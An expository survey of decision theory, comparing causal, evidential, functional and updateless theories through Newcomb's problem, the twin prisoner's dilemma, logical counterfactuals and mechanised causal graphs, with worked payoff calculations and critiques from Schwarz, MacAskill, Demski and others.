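Dai's first version chose an output for each input separately, and in 2010 he found a case where this fails. Two copies of an agent receive the labels 1 and 2, and each wins $10 if they pick different letters, A or B. An agent that considers only its own label has no reason to prefer either letter, but one that chooses a complete mapping from labels to letters can pick "1 → A, 2 → B" and win. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the corrected procedure, in which the agent computes the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs, finds the best one, f\*, and returns f\*(X) when it receives input X.

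In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) identified two separate insights in this work. The first is policy selection, which means choosing a whole mapping. The second is the logical counterfactual, a claim about what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output. They argued that artificial systems need both, because neither standard theory describes an ideal procedure for them to approximate. The 2017 FDT paper concentrates on logical counterfactuals and returns to Pearl's notation. Levinstein and Soares (2020) then presented FDT to philosophers in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

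### The formula and the twins

With x for what the agent has observed, CDT and FDT differ as follows:

CDT: choose the option a that maximises E[U | do(D = a), x]

FDT: choose the option a that maximises E[U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

Here P is the agent's probability distribution and G its graph. The node FDT(P, G, x) in that graph stands for whatever the FDT algorithm returns when given those inputs, so the formula refers to its own result. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that this is harmless because the agent needs only a name for the result, much as we can talk about the millionth digit of pi without knowing it. A CDT agent conditions on its observations, x, while an FDT agent uses them to select which node to set, so its counterfactuals can differ from what it has observed.

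In the twin prisoner's dilemma, let F be the FDT node. The graph G is a logical-causal graph, with these equations:

- F = the output of the FDT algorithm in this dilemma
- D = F
- Twin's act = F
- U = $1,000,000 if both cooperate, $1,000 if both defect, $1,001,000 if only the agent defects and $0 if only the twin defects

The agent then reasons in four steps:

1. Cut F off from its inputs and set F = cooperate.
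2. Follow the arrows. The agent and the twin both cooperate, so U = $1,000,000.
3. Start again with F = defect. Both defect, so U = $1,000.
4. Return the option with the higher figure, which is to cooperate.

A CDT agent could use the same graph, but it would set D and cut the arrow from F to D. The twin's act would then stay the same, so defecting would earn the agent $1,000 more than cooperating.

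The calculation doesn't require a perfect twin. If a random fault reverses the twin's act 1% of the time, then

E[U | do(F = cooperate)] = 99% × $1,000,000 = $990,000

E[U | do(F = defect)] = 1% × $1,001,000 + 99% × $1,000 = $11,000

which are the figures from Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

An FDT agent does not always cooperate, however. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, from the online reference work Arbital, describes an opponent that is only a stone with the word "cooperate" written on it. No arrow leads from F to the stone. Defecting earns $1,001,000 and cooperating earns $1,000,000, so the agent defects.

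The arrows also explain how FDT can recommend both taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. A CDT agent can use the same graph for both problems, with the variables renamed. An FDT agent can't, because the prediction depends on F and the lesion does not. Most of FDT's distinctive advice therefore comes from the graph, so we need a rule for drawing it.

### Subjunctive dependence

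Yudkowsky and Soares's rule relies on a relation they call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function, even if the systems have no common cause. For example, two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, even if they are on opposite sides of the universe and their makers discovered arithmetic independently.

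Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down the sum a calculator shows, her note depends on that sum both causally and subjunctively. Correlation alone does not create subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

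An FDT agent imagines changes in everything that subjunctively depends on its algorithm's output, and in nothing else. This gives a clear answer for exact copies, but a less clear one for a predictor who works from notes or a rough mental model, though Yudkowsky and Soares say the resulting errors weaken the dependence without removing it.

### Supposing that a function has a different output

Suppose the FDT algorithm returns "cooperate" in the twins' dilemma. The algorithm is deterministic, so this is a mathematical fact about it, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336. When the agent works out what would happen if the algorithm returned "defect", it is supposing something mathematically impossible. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. The sprinkler in the garden is different because, although it was on, it could have been off without contradicting any mathematical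 fact.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles. Ideally, they write, the agent would have an operator that takes any mathematical sentence and returns the probabilities that would hold if that sentence were true. Nobody knows how to define such an operator, so they require the graph as an input. For the same reason, Arbital describes FDT as "formally incomplete" and treats TDT as the special case in which someone supplies a Pearl-style graph. In another special case, proof-based decision theory, the agent adds "my algorithm returns a" as a premise in formal logic and sees what it can derive.

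They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, since people already reason about false mathematical claims. One of their examples is that elliptic curves would have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false. The example is awkward, though, because mathematicians proved the theorem by supposing it false and deriving a contradiction.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, makes this one of his main objections. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, an edited version of his report, he writes that "we have no good models for supposing impossible propositions". In ordinary mathematics, a false premise implies everything. If FDT recommends taking one box, supposing that it recommends taking two implies that box B is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square.

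One could block these inferences by letting the agent ignore some consequences of its supposition. Schwarz replies that the agent's beliefs would then no longer be probabilities in the usual sense. The agent would presumably still be certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the supposition is false. But in a coherent probability distribution, whatever follows from certainties is also certain. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the philosopher James Joyce's standard theorem justifying expected utility for CDT also covers FDT. Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem assumes that suppositions leave the agent's probabilities coherent.

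Supplying the graph as an input avoids the explosion. In the twins' dilemma, the agent changes one variable and follows two arrows without deriving anything from the axioms of arithmetic, and every number it computes is well defined. But somebody has to decide what depends on F before the calculation starts. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* treats the missing account of counterpossibles as a problem for FDT separate from the theory's counterintuitive advice.

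*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes a different approach, in which agents never suppose anything impossible. They predict an action's consequences by conditioning on it, as EDT agents do. Because their world models include agents similar to themselves, they can also take account of that similarity, as an FDT agent would. But conditioning keeps every correlation between the act and the world, while FDT's graph was meant to distinguish correlations due to shared reasoning from those due to something like a lesion.

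### Which other facts change

Schwarz also asks whether supposing a different output in one problem should change FDT's outputs in others. Suppose FDT returns B in one problem and B′ in another, and an agent considers what would follow if FDT returned A in the first. If the output in the second problem would change too, the agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem. No general rule settles this. FDT's formula has a separate node for each set of inputs, which suggests that other outputs stay fixed, but the graph could contain arrows between those nodes.

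The change can also affect other people's choices. In a case Schwarz calls Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose, for illustration, that a childless life is worth 10 to him, a life with children is worth 4, and never having existed is worth 0, and that he is 70% sure his father followed FDT. If FDT recommends having children, he gets 4. If it recommends against, there is a 70% chance that he was never born, so his expected utility is 30% × 10 = 3. FDT therefore recommends having children, and he ends up with 4 when he could have had 10 by remaining childless.

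A commenter on Schwarz's blog objected that the story is inconsistent. If every generation reasons this way, each father had children only because of what his own father did, but the first member of the chain had no such reason and would have remained childless. Schwarz replied that he meant a case where the father only probably followed FDT. This seems fair, because uncertainty about the father removes the contradiction without changing FDT's advice.

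Arbital defends the way logical decision theorists choose their counterfactuals by arguing that counterfactuals cannot be wrong in the ordinary sense. No world exists in which the agent acted differently, so there is nothing for a description of that world to match or fail to match. The agent can therefore imagine its alternatives in whatever way makes it richest, as long as its description of the option it actually takes matches what happens.

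But deciding which method of decision-making makes an agent richest requires comparing alternatives, which already involves some kind of counterfactual. Yudkowsky noticed this problem in 2009, when Drescher proposed that agents choose their own method of evaluation by its results. If a CDT agent did this at seven in the morning, it would decide to use TDT with any predictor who examined its code after seven. It would keep using CDT with a predictor who had examined its code earlier, because by CDT's standards the change would come too late to help. Two agents could each choose the method that makes them richest by their own standards and still disagree about which method that is.

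### When two processes run the same algorithm

Subjunctive dependence assumes that we can tell which function a physical system computes. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, denies that there is any fact of the matter. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign where ours would show none, and leaves it out where ours would show one. The machine computes a different function from ours if people there use the sign as we do, but the same function if they use it to mark positive numbers, so nothing inside the machine determines which function it computes.

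The usual reply is that FDT doesn't need the two functions to be identical. If 2 + 2 were 5, our calculator would show 5 and the foreign one −5, so both depend on the same sum whatever we call their algorithms. A decision depends only on whether one output would vary with the other. This reply works well for the calculators but is less helpful for systems that resemble each other only partly. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* gives the example of two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude model. The two are likely to agree on many questions, but that correlation alone doesn't settle whether the newer version's output would change if the older version's algorithm had a different output, and so whether the graph should have an arrow. Arbital concedes that the rules of causal models may not work for logical correlations more complicated than one algorithm running in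 two places.

MacAskill adds that FDT's advice can depend on arbitrarily small changes to the world. If a slight change means the twin no longer counts as running the agent's algorithm, the arrow disappears and the agent should defect. A graph in which dependence weakens gradually would avoid this sudden switch, but it would need a rule for how much each difference weakens the dependence.

He also argues that FDT fails to recommend one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although that recommendation was a large part of its appeal, because many predictors would not use anything like a model of the agent's algorithm. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) includes an extreme version in which the predictor makes the same prediction for every participant. An individual's algorithm then has little or no effect on what is in the opaque box, so an FDT agent should take both boxes.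 This seems to limit what FDT's defenders can promise more than it counts against the theory itself.

### The best-of-3 problem

FDT requires agents to imagine the impossible, and *Operationalizing FDT*, a post that tries to make the theory more precise, describes a case in which a CDT agent does something similar. Someone runs three identical copies of a deterministic agent in identical circumstances. Each copy can press a button or do nothing. The agent loses $1 for every copy that presses, and gains $1,000 if at least two do.

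| What the other two copies do | This copy presses | This copy does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither presses | −$1 | $0 |
| Exactly one presses | $998 | −$1 |
| Both press | $997 | $998 |

An FDT agent sets the output of the algorithm that all three copies run. It chooses "press" because all three copies then press and it gets $1,000 − $3 = $997, while "do nothing" would get it $0.

A CDT agent varies only its own copy's action. Pressing pays only in the middle row, where this copy's press reaches the threshold. But the other two copies are identical, so they must act alike, and the agent gives the middle row a probability of zero. Pressing loses $1 in the other two rows, so all three copies do nothing and the agent gets $0.

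Yet two of the four outcomes that the CDT agent compared are also impossible. In the top row, it presses while its two identical copies don't, and in the bottom row, it does nothing while they both press. Only $0 and $997 can occur, and those are the two outcomes that the FDT agent compared. *Operationalizing FDT* gives a clearer example, in which pressing is free except for a $1 penalty if exactly one copy presses. A CDT agent that expects its copies to do nothing will also do nothing, so it gives up $1,000 to avoid a penalty that can't occur, since identical copies all act the same way.

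The result depends on the copies being exactly alike. If q is the probability that exactly one of the other two presses, pressing the button in the original version gains a CDT agent $1,000q − $1 on average, so it will press if it thinks the chance that the other two differ is more than one in a thousand. If the copies can randomise independently, the best common policy is to press about 99.95% of the time. A CDT agent that expects the others to follow this policy is indifferent between pressing and not pressing, so it may follow the policy too. But if it expects the others to do nothing, it will also do nothing.

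Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, gives a more general argument. Let f be any deterministic decision procedure that returns the best option, and suppose that the best option in situation x is b. To find this out, the procedure has to compare b with some other option c, which means considering what would happen if f(x) were c. But f(x) is b and could not have been anything else. This applies to CDT and EDT as much as to FDT, but the theories differ in what they change when they suppose that f(x) is c. In the best-of-3 problem, a CDT agent supposes that only one copy chooses differently, while an FDT agent supposes that all three do.

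Schwarz rejects the claim that CDT involves impossible suppositions. He says that when we ask what would happen if someone took one box, we imagine that their decision function recommends one box, not that they act against it. This works for an ordinary agent facing a fallible predictor, because the predictor could have made a mistake. It works less well for the three copies, because they share a decision function, and if it returns "press" for one copy, it returns "press" for the others too.

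A defender of CDT could say instead that the imagined copy malfunctions. This gives CDT an advantage, because a faulty circuit is logically possible and a different value for f(x) is not. But the problem stipulates that the copies do not malfunction, and if the agent believes this, it is still basing its choice on a case it has ruled out.

Schwarz suggests that the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which would avoid impossible mathematics because such agents could exist, even if they don't follow FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor has modelled the function the agent actually uses, so the agent would also have to imagine that the predictor's model had changed. If the predictor built her model by examining the agent, an ordinary causal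 arrow from the agent's decision rule to the prediction can represent that change, but there is no such arrow between twins who have never had any contact.

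## Putting the decision rule into the causal graph

The usual causal graph of Newcomb's problem has nodes only for the act, the prediction and the payoff. It has no node for the agent's decision rule, so it can't include an arrow from the rule to the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues add a node for the rule by borrowing the second layer of variables that Kenton and colleagues used to look for agents. (MacDermott and Everitt worked on both papers.) The result is the fullest attempt so far to write the rival decision theories in one notation.

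### Two layers

In a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary variable has its mechanism as an additional parent. In the garden example, the sprinkler's mechanism is its programming, "on if it does not rain". Switching the sprinkler off by hand intervenes on the sprinkler, while reprogramming it intervenes on the mechanism. The mechanism of a decision D is the decision rule R.

Newcomb's problem then has these equations:

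- R = the agent's decision rule, "take one box" or "take both"
- Predictor's method = f(R), a way of predicting this agent that is right 99% of the time
- Prediction = f(Predictor's method, random factors)
- D = the act that follows from R
- U = $1,000,000 if Prediction is "one box", plus $1,000 if the agent takes both boxes

R affects the money through two paths, R → D → U and R → Predictor's method → Prediction → U. No arrow connects D to Prediction, and the two are correlated only because both depend on R. Without the mechanism nodes, we would have to explain the correlation with an arrow that doesn't represent a causal effect, or with a vague "predisposition" that causes both the act and the prediction.

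An EDT agent conditions on D. Its act is evidence about R, and therefore about the prediction, so it takes one box. A CDT agent sets D, which cuts the arrow from R to D. Its act then carries no information about the prediction, so it takes both boxes. An FDT agent sets R and keeps the arrows from R to both D and the prediction. Its expected payoffs are the same as EDT's, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, because R is the only common cause of the act and the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula sets only the algorithm's output for the observation the agent has actually made, while MacDermott and colleagues set the whole rule for simplicity.

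Separating R from D also removes a difficulty with the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. In this version, the agent sees whether box B is full before it chooses, so the graph needs an arrow from Prediction to D. If the predictor were predicting D itself, the graph would also need an arrow from D to Prediction, creating a loop. The loop reflects a real problem with the setup, because an agent could follow the rule "take one box if box B is empty, and both if it is full", and then any prediction of its act would be wrong. MacDermott and colleagues instead have the predictor work out what the agent would do *on seeing a full box*. This response depends only on R, even for an agent that follows this rule, so there is no loop.

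### Six theories and three puzzles

MacDermott and colleagues sort decision theories along two axes. On the first, an evidential agent conditions, a causal agent intervenes in a causal graph, and a functional agent intervenes in a logical-causal graph. On the second, an updateful agent chooses the decision D given what it has observed, while an updateless agent chooses the decision rule R and leaves its observations out of the calculation.

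An updateless agent needs both of those changes. If it chose R but still conditioned on seeing a full box, the million would be there under every rule it considered, and it would take both boxes as before.

| Theory | What the agent maximises | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U \| D = d, observations] | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | E[U \| do(D = d), observations], causal graph | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
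| Updateful FDT | E[U \| do(D = d), observations], logical-causal graph | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E[U \| R = r] | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E[U \| do(R = r)], causal graph | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | E[U \| do(R = r)], logical-causal graph | one box | one box | cooperate |

A CDT agent takes both boxes in the transparent version, according to MacDermott and colleagues' own formula and table. They write at one point that it should take one box, but this is a slip.

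The six theories produce only four patterns of behaviour. EDT matches updateful FDT, and updateless EDT matches FDT, so none of the three puzzles can distinguish evidential agents from functional ones. MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT and FDT differ only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. If the lesion somehow affected people's decision rules, an agent that conditions on R would treat a rule of smoking as evidence of a lesion in its arteries, while an agent that sets R would not.

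They conclude that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, for making decisions and for analysing the incentives of machine-learning systems. This is a substantial concession, because updateless EDT requires only correlations between rules and outcomes. It doesn't need a logical-causal graph, so it avoids the trouble with impossible suppositions.

Updateful FDT requires changing the graph. Setting D would normally cut the arrow from R to D, which would also disconnect D from the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues suggest reversing that arrow, so that choosing an act logically settles which rule the agent has. The prediction then lies downstream of the act, so the agent takes one box.

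### What the twin adds

The updateless CDT row is the most informative in the table. An updateless CDT agent takes one box even in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, but it defects against its twin in the prisoner's dilemma.

In MacDermott and colleagues' version of the dilemma, the agent can see that its opponent has identical source code. It knows that the code will compile into the same policy for both of them, but it can find out what that policy does only by deciding. The physical causal graph has a common cause:

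- R = f(Source code)
- Twin's rule = f(Source code)
- D = the act that follows from R
- Twin's act = the act that follows from Twin's rule

Intervening on R in this graph is like tampering with one compiled copy of the program. It cuts the arrow from Source code to R but does not change the twin's rule. A rule to defect earns the agent $1,000 more than a rule to cooperate, whatever the probability that the twin cooperates, so an updateless CDT agent defects.

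An FDT agent imagines instead that the source code compiles differently everywhere. Its logical-causal graph has an arrow from R to the twin's rule, so setting R changes both acts, and the agent cooperates.

So a CDT agent can solve Newcomb's problem by choosing a rule instead of an act, and it can solve the transparent version if it also ignores what it sees. Neither change helps against the twin, because each player chooses once and observes nothing. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the same is true of the twin version of any game in which the players choose once without observing anything. Logical dependence adds the extra arrow, which is the only part of the graph that no known experiment could establish.

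This narrows the disagreement considerably, because most of the advice that made FDT attractive in Newcomb's problem also follows from updateless CDT, which uses only ordinary physical causation.

However, updateless CDT recommends one box only if the agent's rule physically affects the prediction. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) mentions a predictor who relies on the agent's DNA at birth. DNA would then be a common cause of R and the prediction, just as the source code is a common cause of the two twins' rules. Setting R would leave the prediction unchanged, so an updateless CDT agent would take both boxes. The "one box" in the table therefore applies to predictors who examine the agent's rule, or something the rule affects. An FDT agent might still take one box if it thinks the predictor used the DNA to work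 out what its algorithm would return.

### Garrabrant's three axes

The two axes simplify an earlier scheme by Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation with two philosophers at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Garrabrant described a cube with three axes:

- algorithm or physical object (what the agent takes itself to be)
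- causal or evidential
- updateless or updateful

MacDermott and colleagues have six theories for the cube's eight corners because they argue that the algorithm axis makes no difference to an evidential agent. Evidence about what such an agent decides here and now is also evidence about what similar agents decide in similar situations, and vice versa. Only a causal agent has to settle which of these decisions it is controlling, so MacDermott and colleagues treat the algorithm axis as a choice between two notions of causation.

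Garrabrant thought that FDT was mainly about the algorithm axis. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, added that Yudkowsky and Soares had meant to take a side on that axis and on updatelessness, but to stay neutral between counterfactuals and conditionals. He said they used causal graphs largely because these were easier to explain to philosophers. If Bensinger is right, the "FDT" in MacDermott and colleagues' table is one member of a wider family of theories, and what they call updateless EDT may be another.

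The philosopher Joe Carlsmith remarked that he had been "rounding FDT off to 'updateless CDT'". This mistake is easy to make when thinking about Newcomb's problem, but the twin's dilemma shows how the two theories differ.

Abram Demski, another MIRI researcher, proposed splitting the algorithm axis in three. An agent can evaluate an act by one instance of itself, the same act by all its instances, or a whole policy. Someone can accept that they control all their copies without seeing that they also control what those copies would do in other circumstances. Demski thought this position was once common on LessWrong, and that people who held it would get the ordinary Newcomb's problem right but find the transparent one confusing. MacDermott and colleagues' graph merges the second and third options, because setting R changes a whole policy. Demski also described updateful FDT as basically Yudkowsky's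 timeless decision theory. MacDermott and colleagues cite the exchange, but believed that no such variant had appeared in the literature.

### Imposing a theory on a population

Sjölander puts a similar variable into a structural causal model, but he uses it to score decision theories against each other. His model of Newcomb's problem has an extra node for what the agent believes, because he thinks that decision theorists too often run beliefs and facts together:

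- Background = f(random factors), which covers things like age, sex and education
- Theory = f(Background, random factors)
- Beliefs = f(Background, Theory, random factors)
- Prediction = f(Background, Theory, random factors)
- D = f(Theory, Beliefs, Background, random factors)
- U = x if the agent takes both boxes, plus z if Prediction is "one box"

Here x is the small prize and z is the large one. The graph has an arrow from Theory to Prediction if the predictor can detect something that a person's way of reasoning affects, such as eye movements or brain activity.

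A theory's score is E[U | do(Theory = t)], the average payoff if a policy-maker made everyone follow theory t. Sjölander assumes that agents have accurate beliefs about whatever their theory tells them to calculate, and that the predictor is good enough for EDT agents to take one box. Let p(t) be the probability of a two-box prediction when everyone follows t. The scores are

CDT: x + z × (1 − p(CDT))

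EDT: z × (1 − p(EDT))

and CDT scores higher if

p(CDT) − p(EDT) < x/z

With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001. If switching everyone from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a two-box prediction from 50% to 50.1%, both theories score $500,000.

EDT agents compare a different quantity with the same ratio. They take one box if

P(two-box prediction | D = both) − P(two-box prediction | D = one) > x/z

The left side is now the correlation between act and prediction, not the causal effect of the theory. Suppose the predictor looks only at education and predicts correctly for 60% of people who take one box and 60% of those who take both. The correlation is 60% − 40% = 20 percentage points, far above the threshold, so EDT agents take one box. But making everyone follow EDT changes nobody's education, so the causal effect is zero and each person ends up $1,000 worse off than under CDT.

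Whether a real EDT agent would make this mistake depends on what it knows about itself. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, the statistician Radford Neal discusses a story in which a predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. In her place, an agent using MacDermott and colleagues' formula for EDT would take both boxes, because the formula conditions on what the agent has observed. Sjölander defines EDT by population averages, which leave out facts about the individual contestant, so his EDT agent would take only the opaque box, even though it is empty.

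Sjölander knows that averages can mislead, and he proposes *personal decision theory*, in which agents maximise what they expect each act to yield for themselves. Suppose smoking is the better choice for 70% of people and refraining is better for the other 30%, with a utility of 1 for the better choice and 0 for the worse. In a population of CDT agents, everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.7, while followers of personal decision theory average 1. Sjölander proves that his theory is optimal if beliefs are accurate and the theory affects utility only through the act. But "accurate" here means that each agent knows exactly what each act would yield for it, and lacking that knowledge is most of what makes such choices hard. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition if Theory affects Prediction, and in that case personal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

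Sjölander's score isn't neutral between theories, though he presents it as a common standard for all of them. Its formula, E[U | do(Theory = t)], is almost the one for updateless CDT, with a theory in place of a rule. Someone who accepts CDT's own standard judges an act by its effects once the boxes are full, and so has no reason to care what would have happened if a policy-maker had retrained everyone beforehand.

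The score can also be applied to the twin's dilemma, which Sjölander doesn't discuss because the agents in his model act independently. A policy-maker who retrains the whole population retrains both twins. Two EDT agents would then get $1,000,000 each and two CDT agents $1,000 each, so cooperation scores higher without any logical-causal graph. Updateless CDT recommends defecting only because the agent imagines changing one twin at a time.

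### How much the choice of graph decides

Once the graph is drawn, the decision usually follows in a line or two of reasoning. An updateless CDT agent takes one box if an arrow leads from R to the prediction, and both boxes if R and the prediction have only a common cause. A sceptic could object that the theories contribute very little, because whoever draws the graph has already determined the answer.

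Demski (2019), in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, gives the sceptic some support, by arguing that the three theories coincide if we represent decisions in certain ways. The argument builds on an earlier one that CDT and EDT give the same advice to an agent that knows itself well enough. The mechanised graph makes this easy to see. EDT and CDT disagree about Newcomb's problem because the act is evidence about R. If the agent already knows R, its act has nothing further to reveal, and

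E[U | D = d, R = r] = E[U | do(D = d), R = r]

Suppose the agent knows that its rule is to take one box 90% of the time, using a random number that the predictor can't foresee. The predictor has examined the rule, and box B is full with some probability p. Whatever p is, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, and this now holds for EDT as well as CDT. An agent that uses either theory and knows it has this rule will therefore prefer to take both boxes, even when the rule tells it to take one.

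The argument has some demanding premises. Every act needs a probability above zero, because an agent can't condition on something it is certain not to do. Only the chosen rule may influence which act the randomisation produces. Demski's *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018) calls this the hardest assumption to accept. The agent also has to know its own act at least as well as the predictor does. In the exchange with Open Philanthropy, Demski said that if the predictor knows better, an EDT agent will learn to take one box. A CDT agent that learns causal relations by experiment may too, since its experiments would never show that its act has no effect on the prediction.

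In an ordinary probabilistic graph, an agent becomes certain of whatever it observes. To bring in UDT, Demski switches to Jessica Taylor's format, which describes a decision problem as a series of situations in which an agent without memory receives an observation and acts. The agent can't distinguish between situations that produce the same observation. When the predictor works by simulating the agent, one of the situations is the simulation.

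This changes CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem. Cooper and colleagues consider an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the real agent or the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it is real, taking one box costs $1,000. One box is therefore better by

50% × $1,000,000 − 50% × $1,000 = $499,500

and a CDT agent takes it. Even with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the simulation, one box is still better, by $1. Neal reaches the same verdict for predictors who simulate thoughts, which he thinks is the only way to be almost perfectly accurate. For predictors who rely on categories such as education, he recommends both boxes, also on CDT's grounds.

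The method reaches further than literal simulation. Cooper and colleagues describe a woman who thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, her twin will cooperate with probability

1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

each time someone asks her. She can treat the twin as if the twin ran three simulations of her, noted what the majority did, and copied it five times out of six. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of such relationships, CDT with suitable beliefs about which copy one is permits the policy that would have looked best in advance. The relationship has to be at least continuous. If the twin's behaviour jumps at some value of p, there are cases in which no reasonable beliefs of this kind will do. The picture also differs from FDT's. A CDT agent that may be a simulation thinks it controls either the prediction or the real act, without knowing which, whereas an FDT agent thinks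 it controls both.

That difference mattered for Demski's equation. Wei Dai objected in the comments with the example of a driver who comes to two identical exits and can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. He should keep driving, and a UDT agent does. But a CDT agent whose policy is always to leave can be certain it is at the first exit, because it never reaches the second. If it drove on just this once, its later self would leave at the second exit and it would get 0 instead of 1, so it sees no reason to change. The three copies in the best-of-3 problem did nothing for the same reason.

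Demski accepted the correction. CDT with these beliefs permits the best policy, but it can also permit worse ones. In a note at the top of the post, Demski now withdraws support for its general direction but still supports most of its particular observations.

Dai's driver example also partly answers the sceptic. Both agents face the same road and the same payoffs, but only one of them can get stuck at the first exit, so the choice of theory still matters after the problem has been represented. Modellers also can't draw whatever arrows give the result they want, because whether a predictor examined someone's reasoning, DNA or education is a fact that an investigator could check. The sceptic has a stronger case about the arrow between twins, because two people can agree on every physical detail of both machines and still disagree about whether to draw it.

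## Whether a counterfactual should keep what the agent has observed

An agent that intervenes on its rule instead of its act must still decide how to use what it already knows. In causal modelling, computing a counterfactual starts with updating beliefs about the actual situation on the evidence. An updateless agent compares policies without updating on its evidence. The two procedures can lead to opposite choices even when they use the same graph and intervene on the same variable.

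### Evidence first

The three steps that answered the question about the sprinkler are abduction, action and prediction. von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, illustrate them with a small model:

- X = ε₁
- Y = X + ε₂
- Z = X + Y + ε₃

The three ε's are independent background conditions that average zero. Suppose someone observes X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and asks what would have happened if Y had been 3.

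1. Abduction: solve for the background conditions. They must be ε₁ = 1, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = −1.
2. Action: replace the equation for Y with Y = 3.
3. Prediction: recompute the rest. X is still 1, and Z is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

The procedure keeps what the observations reveal about the background, but the observations themselves can change. For example, Z was 2, but in the counterfactual it is 3. This matters when an agent's own rule has helped to produce what the agent sees.

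### A full box

The following equations describe the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the prediction is about the agent's response to a full box:

- R = "one box" or "both", the agent's response to a full box
- Error = yes with probability 1%, otherwise no
- Box B = full if R is "one box" and Error is no, or if R is "both" and Error is yes; otherwise empty
- D = the response in R if box B is full, otherwise take both
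- U = the money in whatever the agent takes

Suppose the agent's rule is "both" and it sees a full box. By abduction, it infers that the predictor made one of her rare errors. It then sets D to "one box". The box stays full, so the agent would have received $1,000,000 instead of $1,001,000, and taking both is better.

An updateless agent skips abduction. It sets R and leaves the chance of an error at 1%:

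E[U | do(R = both)] = 99% × $1,000 + 1% × $1,001,000 = $11,000

E[U | do(R = one box)] = 99% × $1,000,000 + 1% × $1,000 = $990,010

The final $10 comes from the unlucky cases in which the agent finds box B empty and takes the $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues give the same two totals, but their footnote for the first omits the extra $1,000 in the lucky case, so the sum as printed comes to $10,990.

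The two agents set different variables, but they would still disagree if the first agent kept its abduction and set R. It has inferred that Error is yes. With the rule "one box", the same error would have made the predictor expect "both", so she would have left box B empty and the agent would have received $1,000. Its actual rule therefore looks better by a million dollars. An agent whose rule is "one box" reasons in the same way from its own full box. It infers that Error is no and concludes that the rule "both" would have earned it $1,000 instead of $1,000,000, so it too approves of the rule it already has.

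The answer changes if the agent thinks it is equally likely to have either rule. A full box then leaves the chance of an error at 1%, so the three steps give the updateless figures of $990,010 and $11,000.

These results assume that the same error would have made the prediction wrong under either rule. If the predictor's errors under the two rules are instead independent, a two-boxer with a full box expects $990,010 from the other rule, still less than the $1,001,000 in front of it. As in Ted's case, the predictor's accuracy alone doesn't determine the counterfactual.

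Box B depends on R and not on D because otherwise an agent that takes one box only when box B is empty could falsify every prediction. The claim that 99% of one-boxers find a million avoids causal language, but it is also false of such agents, because those who take one box have all found box B empty. The philosopher Christopher Meacham banned such policies to avoid this problem. MacDermott and colleagues don't need a ban, because a predictor who predicts the rule can have any degree of accuracy with any agent. She will usually predict correctly that this agent would take both boxes if it saw that box B was full, so she will leave box B empty. The agent will then take only that box and get nothing.

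### When the observation makes a difference

An updateless agent still uses information. Its policy specifies an act for every observation, so if it sees rain it takes an umbrella. The value of a rule r is an average over the observations o that the agent might make:

E[U | do(R = r)] = Σ P_r(o) × E_r[U | o]

Here P_r(o) is the chance of observing o under that rule, and E_r[U | o] is the expected utility after observing it. In ordinary problems, P_r(o) is the same for every rule, and E_r[U | o] depends only on what the agent does after seeing o. The agent can then choose the best act for each observation separately, as an updateful agent does. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* says that the two principles lead to identical policies in normal problems.

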